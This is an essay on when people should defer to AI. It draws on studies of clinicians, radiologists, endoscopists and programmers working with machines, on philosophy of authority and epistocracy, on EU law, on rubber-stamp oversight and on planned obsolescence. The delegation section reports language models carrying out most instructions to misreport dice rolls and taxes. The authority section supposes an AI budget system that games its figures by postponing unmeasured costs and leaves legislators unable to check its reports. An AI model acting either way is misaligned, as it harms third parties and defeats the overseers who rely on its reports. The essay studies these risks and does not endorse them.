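So Zagzebski is right about a doctor who has only her general impression to go on, and Lackey about one who can recognise a tenfold overdose. Such an error is easy to spot from outside the system, so in these cases $h$ is close to 1 and $f$ is close to 0.

The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal, because a machine that learned from doctors' diagnoses may make the same mistakes they do. In the extreme case, the machine errs only where the doctor also errs, so she is never right when they disagree. Even a perfect judge of their disagreements would then reach only 90% accuracy, the same as the machine alone. A human overseer is most useful when the machine makes mistakes that a person would not.

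### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this question long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared professionals' judgment with simple statistical rules, using about twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as whether students would do well at college or prisoners would break parole. In all but one study, the rule did about as well as the professionals or better.

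William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Around half the studies were close to a tie, and the experts clearly won in only eight. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although an interview seems like the kind of evidence a formula can't use.

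Most of these rules were crude, and some only added up a few scores. A large part of their advantage was consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how individual clinicians read a personality test. Each formula gave the same score the same weight every time, and the formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

Meehl saw that there must be exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning, you should ignore the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that experts who are free to overrule a formula usually find too many such exceptions, and would do better to follow it every time.

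The evidence on AI looks similar. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, a machine alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the machine's output and made the final decision. On average, people with a machine outscored people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone.

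When people alone outperformed the machine, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the machine was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

One set of experiments shows this by using the same screen layout and a machine with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, little better than guessing. With the machine's help they reached 69%, less than they would have scored by copying it. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, and with help they reached 90%. If the errors were independent, someone who always knew which answer to trust would have reached 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Both tasks therefore left plenty of room to do better than either the person or the machine alone, but people with help did so only on the birds.

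Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They didn't test this, but it fits the formula, because better judgement would raise $h$ and lower $f$. If they are right, the outlook for human overseers is poor, because machines will be the stronger partner in more and more tasks.

Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT-style systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool 420 papers on generative AI, and found nearly the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the evidence, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Results were better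 where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may help, or researchers may divide it when a task lends itself to that.

### Doctors with machines

Medicine has some of the best trials of people working with machines, and in some of them the combination works well. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. Under the usual method, two radiologists read each one. Under the other, a program scored each mammogram for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. According to Sánchez, radiologists using the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and had 44% less reading. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with the program,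 at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

In the MASAI trial, the radiologists deferred to the program about how much attention each image needed, but made the diagnosis themselves. A radiologist can also check a marked area in seconds by looking at it.

Checking a language model's argument for a diagnosis takes a long time. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have scored higher on these cases by submitting the model's answers. Perhaps they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions,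 but the trial didn't test either explanation.

The trial does not establish that doctors should copy the model in a clinic, because it used only six cases, and a written case already contains the facts that a doctor has to draw out of a patient. The same group got a better result in a later trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, in which 92 physicians described how they would manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without.

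Other experiments have tested what happens when the machine is wrong, which is when human oversight is supposed to help. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

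These radiologists' errors were no longer independent of the machine's. In the worked example, the machine gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and the doctor gets 8 of those 10 right because she is as accurate on them as on any others. If the machine misleads her and her accuracy on those cases falls to 20%, she gets only 2 right. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, since its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and no patient's health depended on the answers.

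A program can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median reader found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when working with a program that had failed to mark them. Training may not be enough to protect people from a system's errors. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

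People trust bad advice from human experts as well as from machines. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, it misled them about equally. A junior doctor who trusts a confident consultant runs the same risk, but an AI system could mislead doctors in every hospital in the country at once.

### Losing the ability to check

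Deference can weaken the skill that makes it safe. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Suppose the doctor in the example stops practising the skill because she defers to the machine, and her own accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. She is now right in 7 of 34 disagreements, or about 21%, down from 31%. She therefore has a stronger reason to defer than before.

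The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen. For a trial, it ran only on certain dates. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only examinations done without the program, 795 from the three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the program arrived and 22.4% after.

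With the program switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% they found with it off but less than the rate before the program was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials of such programs may also overstate the benefit. If the doctors in the comparison group have grown used to AI, part of the apparent benefit may come from their getting worse without it.

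Other things besides the program changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors might well find fewer adenomas. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change.

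In Scientific American, Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in medicine, took the study as a sign that even highly skilled professionals may get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI. But three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for an average of 27 years. They may instead have stopped looking as hard, as Budzyń and colleagues also suggest. Reduced attention would be just as bad for patients but much easier to reverse.

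A Norwegian trial gives some support to this milder reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar program. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the last figure wasn't significantly better than the first. The program helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but had no measurable effect on their skill afterwards.

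Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may wear off after doctors stop using AI. But their trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a growth to a rise of about an eighth. Three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

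All these doctors had done at least a hundred colonoscopies before they began using the machine. A beginner who has a machine from the first day may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment in which engineers who relied on AI understood their work less well. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

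The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin equate with two grade points, and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code. The programmers without AI probably did better on these because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic observes in its account of the trial that people will still need such skills to catch errors in what AI produces.

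How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
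| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it, and they learned far more. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts might have scored well with any approach. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure whether the gap would last through a month of real work with Trio or close as soon as something broke.

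### Which lost skills are missed

People have handed skills over to tools since they began to write things down, and few regret being unable to work out a square root by hand. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that the usual result was specialisation, not decline. They think the danger comes from handing work over without deciding what people should keep. They also think generative AI differs from earlier tools because it can take over weighing evidence as well as memorising and calculating. This is a position paper with no measurements, but the distinction is useful.

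People who defer to a more capable system may still need the skill it replaces, in case the system fails. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it pointless. It resumed the lessons in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites' signals, and officers wouldn't have time to learn to use a sextant once that happened.

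This suggests that a skill is worth keeping if, when the machine is missing or wrong, serious harm would follow before anyone could relearn the skill or find a person or another machine that still has it. Calculating square roots by hand doesn't meet this test, since there is always another calculator. Navigation does, though a ship needs only a few people who can do it. Debugging also meets it, at least while machines write code with faults they can't find themselves, but remembering Trio's commands does not. A skill can also be worth keeping because people need it to learn another skill that meets the test.

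Doctors' ability to find adenomas unaided is still worth keeping, because clinics do many colonoscopies without a detection program and a missed adenoma may become a cancer years later. If every clinic had a reliable program and a backup, and the program found more adenomas than any doctor could, the unaided skill would matter much less, and patients' welfare would no longer be a good reason to insist on it.

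On average, the harm from deskilling rarely outweighs the benefit of deference, but the average is misleading when failures happen all at once. Suppose the machine in the worked example is unavailable one day in a hundred, and the doctor's own accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%. Averaged over all her patients, her lost skill lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, while following the machine on the other 99 days raises it by nearly ten points. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and hospitals in several countries had to postpone operations. If all of a country's doctors depended on one diagnostic program, a similar fault could leave them all without it at the same time.

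A simple precaution is for the doctor to write down her own answer before she sees the machine's. This keeps her in practice and prevents the machine's answer from influencing her first judgement. It also gives the clinic a record of every disagreement, which it can compare with the true diagnoses, once it learns them, to work out whether her overruling the machine helps. Getting people to do this may be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about a third of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway.

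## Who has the right to decide, and who answers for it?

A surgeon may be right that the lump on a patient's neck should come out, but she can't operate if the patient refuses, even foolishly. Her skill is a reason to listen to her, but it doesn't give her the right to operate without consent. Governments mostly lack such consent, because few people ever agreed to the state they live under, and nobody can decline its taxes. Rulers need some other basis for their authority, and since Plato, philosophers have been tempted by the idea that those who know best should rule.

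### Why knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss

David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls this idea the "expert/boss fallacy". He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but asks, "what makes you boss?" If one religion were true, its followers would know best how everyone should live, but that wouldn't entitle them to force atheists to obey, because atheists can reasonably deny that they are experts. Estlund thinks some people are owed a justification they can accept, even when they are mistaken, but he doesn't extend this to everyone. Someone who thinks his race should rule the others, for example, has no say in whether a justification is acceptable.

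In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applied this to the proposal that educated people should get extra votes. Education may improve their judgement, but they may also share biases that outweigh the improvement. He claims only that a reasonable citizen could suspect this, not that it is true. A citizen could have the same suspicion about a machine that a company trained.

Estlund also denies that fairness is all we want from democracy, since tossing a coin would be just as fair and much cheaper. He compares an election with a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to find the truth in a way that people with very different views can accept. Democracy, he says, is the best method of finding good answers *among those that are generally acceptable*. If a machine built up such a good public record that no reasonable person could doubt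 it, his theory might support using it instead of elections.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection doesn't block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. It gives a more modest reason for caution, which is that the feasible options may depend on who is choosing. Voters might grumble but pay a tax that their parliament had passed, and refuse to pay the same tax if a machine had imposed it. A machine's budget could then turn out worse than parliament's even if it was better on paper.

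### A machine that writes better budgets

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, comes closer to saying that good results can give someone authority. According to his *normal justification thesis*, an authority is legitimate over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. A hiker already has reason to avoid avalanches, so a warden who is better at predicting them can have authority over which paths she takes. Raz adds that this applies only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker wouldn't be entitled to choose a woman's husband, even if he would choose better than she would.

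Suppose an AI system's budgets would give a country shorter hospital queues and less debt than its parliament's. Citizens already have reason to want both, so the system seems to pass Raz's main test for legitimate authority. But Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that people must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. That is harder when the authority sets budgets than when it makes diagnoses, which a biopsy can check, because a country never finds out how the rejected budget would have turned out. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Raz requires people only to assess an authority's record, not to understand its reasoning. Rost argues that a system far more capable than its subjects would threaten even their ability to do that. It might, for example,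 produce excellent figures for ten years by postponing costs that nobody had thought to measure.

Some budget decisions can't be checked against past results. No forecast can settle whether the next billion should go to nursing homes or universities, because that depends on what the old and the young owe each other.

It is also unclear how Raz's condition about deciding for oneself applies to a whole country, since one voter among 40 million hardly decides anything. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that a society must authorise certain decisions itself to be autonomous. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* adds that rule by a machine would give a people too little chance to build a record of moral achievement. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade before Parliament abolished it in 1807, and a machine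 that imposed the ban would have deprived them of that achievement. But doing so twenty years earlier would have saved hundreds of thousands of Africans from British slave ships. The argument is much more persuasive for decisions about parks and museums than for decisions about grave injustices.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues against Raz's thesis itself, because he thinks better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A man might be fitter if he obeyed the personal trainer next door, but she has no right to order him to do push-ups. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012), Rondel similarly denies that good outcomes can fully explain why democratic decisions bind people.

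A parliament can get much of the benefit without giving up its authority. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, but ministers still set the inflation target and Parliament can repeal the arrangement. A budget system could likewise draft and forecast while legislators choose the aims and vote on the result. Its authority would come from the legislators' decision to use it, which they would make because of its skill. Rost warns that such delegation works only while those who delegate can monitor the work and take the power back. If legislators relied on the system's own reports to judge its performance, they would keep the legal power to take back control but not the practical ability to use it.

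### Brennan's case against ignorant voters

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) asks what entitles each voter to a share of power over everybody else. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He thinks nobody should have to accept such a verdict, even if it happens to be correct. His *competence principle* says it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, as a result of incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. He applies this principle to elections too, and concludes that only people who can show some political competence should be allowed to vote.

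This is a moderate form of *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. Brennan concedes that it may also be unjust, because people with reasonable doubts could object to it, but he considers it less unjust than giving every adult a vote.

The competence principle sets only a minimum standard, so it doesn't favour machines over all voters. Patients have a right to a competent surgeon, not the best one in the world, and similarly voters don't become incompetent just because a machine surpasses them. The principle also requires decisions to be made in a morally reasonable way, which is hard to confirm in a system that nobody understands. Machines could also weaken the case for excluding voters, since someone who knows nothing about trade policy can now ask one to explain it.

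Brennan also argues, more tentatively, that a restricted electorate would probably govern better. But if better results justify letting only knowledgeable people vote, even better results would seem to justify replacing those voters with a machine. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, says that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to consider that replacement obligatory once the machine was reliable enough. He adds that a machine might avoid a common objection to epistocracy, that it treats some people as wiser or worthier than others, because nobody would have a vote.

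That equality wouldn't last long if a few engineers could retrain the ruler. Even if nobody could, the political philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost applies to machines, would consider citizens unfree. He thinks people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not that power is used, as a slave is unfree even under a kind master.

The public is less worried than the philosophers about replacing politicians with AI. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Some respondents may have been judging politicians more than AI.

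### Taking moral advice from a machine

Whoever writes a budget has to answer moral questions as well as economic ones. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills explains why it seems odd to take moral answers on trust. She imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but accepts a reliable friend's word that eating it is wrong. If the friend is right, Hills allows that Eleanor may now *know* that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, so she couldn't explain it to anyone else or work out whether it applies to oysters. Hills thinks such understanding matters because people need it to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. Eleanor would lack the same understanding if she took a language model's word instead of a friend's.

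David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if you know an adviser judges better than you whether an action would wrong someone, following your own judgement makes you more likely to wrong that person. Wanting to understand morality for yourself is a poor reason to make someone else bear that risk, much as a surgeon's love of difficult operations is a poor reason to refuse a safer machine.

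The two views conflict less than they seem to. A doctor who has to decide tonight whether to turn off a ventilator should listen to an adviser she has good reason to trust. She can also ask for its reasons and think them through, which can lead to understanding in a way that a verdict alone can't.

Enoch's argument assumes that we can tell which advisers are reliable, but no test can confirm that turning off a ventilator was right in the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates this difficulty using MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. A professional ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and then said which response was right. The program learned to predict her answers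 in new cases. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so even a perfect score would have shown only that it agreed with its trainer. Language models learn from far more people, but someone still has to choose whose approval counts during training.

Readers, however, like language models' moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher on nearly every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. University students had written the human evaluations, so Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder test in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), using dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York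 Times column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

These ratings don't show that the advice was correct, because people who need an adviser usually can't tell which advice is right. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that sophisticated language may shape how intelligent a model seems. The readers also didn't have to follow the advice and live with the results.

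### How delegation affects honesty

People who hand a decision to a machine may also behave worse themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants privately observed ten die rolls and reported the results. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

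The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

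In a second experiment, with 801 people, the roughly 600 in the machine groups could either delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out. The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the dial had seven settings and anyone who chose one other than "maximize accuracy" counted as at least a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead.

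Later experiments compared human and machine agents. When 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask for significantly more of it from machines than from people. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. These ranges cover the dice game and a tax game in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each instruction reduced cheating the most, but somebody would have to write a new ban for every task.

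Companies have since replaced the models in the study, and cheating for a few cents isn't the same as ordering a crime. Still, employees who refuse orders are an important safeguard, as the KGB unit was in Moscow in 1991, and a more obedient workforce would weaken that safeguard.

Shame and fines do not work on a machine as they do on a person, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what the machine does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine that learns does something neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, and it seems unfair to blame either. But someone can owe compensation without being to blame. A firm pays for the damage when its delivery driver hits a wall, even if it hired and trained him carefully. New EU rules that apply from December 2026 make software companies liable for harm from defective products,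 even if nobody proves the companies were at fault.

The opposite danger is that the nearest person gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, which had designed the test and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

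### Rule by systems that citizens can't follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher uses *algocracy* for government in which computer systems gather and sort the information used in decisions, and steer or make those decisions. (Lechterman uses the word for something more extreme, a machine that rules by its own view of justice.) Danaher worries about a version in which ministers and judges can stay in office but rely on systems whose reasoning neither they nor the public can follow. Like Estlund, he thinks people must be able to assess the case for decisions that bind them.

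Danaher distinguishes systems that officials keep hidden from systems that are too complex to understand. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme was the hidden kind. It took people's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, and demanded repayment if the result didn't fit their benefit claims. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The arithmetic was simple, but many recipients didn't know how the government had reached its figure and had to look for old payslips to disprove it. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A more complex system may make fewer mistakes like this, but publishing its billions of internal numbers wouldn't help people contest the mistakes it did make.

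Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that even when a decision is justified, people need explanations that show whether it followed a proper procedure and whether whoever made it had the right to. A man jailed by a secret court has a complaint even if he is guilty. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis the builders of powerful AI consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue it.

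Most citizens already can't follow a central bank's models, but outside economists can, and they say so when they think the bank is wrong. Rost argues that checks on power that normally work independently would begin to fail together if the ruler were far more capable than the ruled, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the ruler. If no economist can find the mistake in a budget written by a machine, auditors, courts and journalists will miss it too.

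### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a specific law allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

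EU limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing seemed to leave a gap. The German agency SCHUFA calculates credit scores that banks use to decide on loans. SCHUFA could claim that it only supplied a number, and the bank could claim that an employee had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025 the court added that people must get an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

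The EU's AI Act classes many systems that score credit, select job applicants or assess benefits claims as high-risk. Article 14 will require providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule its output and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

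Neither article would do much to restrain a machine that wrote a national budget. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, and a budget affects everyone without singling anyone out. Voters would have to rely on their constitution instead.

### When a signature is worth something

A human signature may satisfy a rule without protecting anyone. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor had signed every rejection, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. After reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what such policies ask, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe.

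An official's signature shows that she has checked a decision only if she has enough time to check it. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, an official who works seven hours can check at most 28 cases a day. If her manager expects 100, she has to sign at least 72 without checking them properly. She also needs evidence other than the machine's score, and permission to disagree with the machine. If she can approve a decision with one click but has to write a page to overrule it, she will probably approve too many.

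An employer can test how well its staff check a machine's decisions. Airport security systems sometimes insert a fake image of a gun into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. A benefits office could similarly plant wrong decisions among the machine's real ones, then measure how many its staff catch and how many sound decisions they reverse. Counting how often staff overrule the machine isn't enough, because someone who overruled it at random would appear to be checking carefully.

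This test has a limit, because people can plant only mistakes that they understand. If overseers can't check a system's decisions, they can't vouch for those decisions by signing them, but they can still accept responsibility for using the system. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship at night while her captain was asleep in his cabin, and seven sailors died. The Navy removed him from command because he was responsible for how his crew ran the ship. A minister who signs a budget written by a machine could answer for it in the same way, if she can limit what the system does, switch it off, and lose her job when it fails.

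## Is human obsolescence planned?

In the 1920s the world's leading light bulb makers formed a cartel called Phoebus and agreed that a household bulb should burn for about 1,000 hours, although many bulbs had been lasting longer. They tested one another's bulbs and fined any member whose bulbs lasted too long. The limit made some technical sense, because a longer-lasting bulb gives less light for the same electricity. But the fines leave little doubt that the companies planned to shorten the bulbs' lives.

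*Planned obsolescence* means designing a product to wear out or look dated sooner than it needs to, so that customers will buy another. Bernard London (1932), in *Ending the Depression Through Planned Obsolescence*, wanted the American government to adopt this as policy. Perhaps ten million people were out of work, warehouses were full, and frightened households were making their cars, tyres and clothes last longer.

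London proposed that officials give every product, from shoes to buildings, a fixed lease of life when it was made. After that date it would be legally "dead". The owner could hand it in for a receipt, or keep it and pay a tax. Receipts would count towards sales tax, so someone buying a $100 radio could use $10 worth to cover a 10% tax. If unemployment was high, the government would destroy the old goods so that factories had to replace them. If the factories were already busy, it could let the goods live another year or two. (Paying the same workers to make additional furniture would have employed just as many people and left the country with more furniture.)

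London's plan was nearly the opposite of a plan to make people obsolete, because he wanted to destroy things so that people would be needed. He pointed out that governments conscript young men and send them to be killed, and asked why they shouldn't conscript "the dead things—material, not human" instead.

The comparison with people is also imperfect because the Phoebus companies built a weakness into their own product, while AI companies are building a rival to human workers without making those workers any worse at their jobs. A closer comparison is General Motors, which restyled its cars every year so that last year's model looked old even though it still ran well. But workers, unlike cars, have a great deal to lose when they are replaced, and they can object, vote, and buy shares in the companies that make their replacements.

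### Four relations to an outcome

Suppose a town builds a bypass, and the petrol station on the high street closes because the traffic has gone. If the owner of a rival station campaigned for the bypass to put that station out of business, he *aimed at* the closure. If a town planner approved the bypass only to make the streets quieter, but knew the station would close, she *accepted* the closure. If she thought the station would probably survive but might not, she *risked* the closure.

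Or perhaps there was no bypass, and drivers began, one by one, to fill up at a supermarket on their way to work. This closed the station, although no one intended it and most of the drivers would have liked to keep it.

One way to tell whether someone aims at an effect or only accepts it is to ask whether she would feel she had failed if it never happened. The rival would be annoyed if the petrol station survived, while the planner would probably be pleased.

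People are only partly excused for a harm they didn't aim at. The planner could have warned the owner or found money to compensate him. In English law, a jury may find that a killer intended a death he didn't want, if he knew his actions were virtually certain to cause it. So a company that is sure its product will put people out of work is responsible for those job losses, whether or not it wants them.

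### What AI companies say they want

A small American start-up has published the plainest aim. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced a company that would help to bring about "the full automation of the economy". The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise whole jobs, including dealing with colleagues and changing plans when something goes wrong. The founders measure their market by total wages, which they estimate at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They want to realise the benefits of automation "as soon as possible".

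The founders do aim to replace human labour, as a means to abundance. If machines made everyone rich while accountants went on doing the accounts, the founders would have the abundance they hope for but not the full automation they announced. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they reject the alternative of tools that only assist people. They argue that a cleaner with a robotic arm still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They think full automation is both inevitable and desirable, and list benefits such as longer lives and an end to chronic pain.

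All those benefits are for people, so the founders are not aiming at obsolescence of worth. Whether they are aiming at economic obsolescence depends on what they think would happen to wages, and many economists would say that people could still earn something in a fully automated economy. But the founders come closer to planning economic obsolescence than anyone else on record, and they do so openly. Both documents are on their website, and the second ends with an invitation to apply for a job. When Besiroglu announced his move from Epoch AI, which he had co-founded, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US publicly called him a traitor, Fortune reported.

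Mechanize's aims are not good evidence of what larger companies want. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how much paid work machines can do better than people, which may sound similar, but the company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The definition commits OpenAI to surpassing people at most paid work, but the company could achieve everything it says it wants while everyone still had a well-paid job. Even so, OpenAI can foresee that employers might stop paying people to do work that machines do better.

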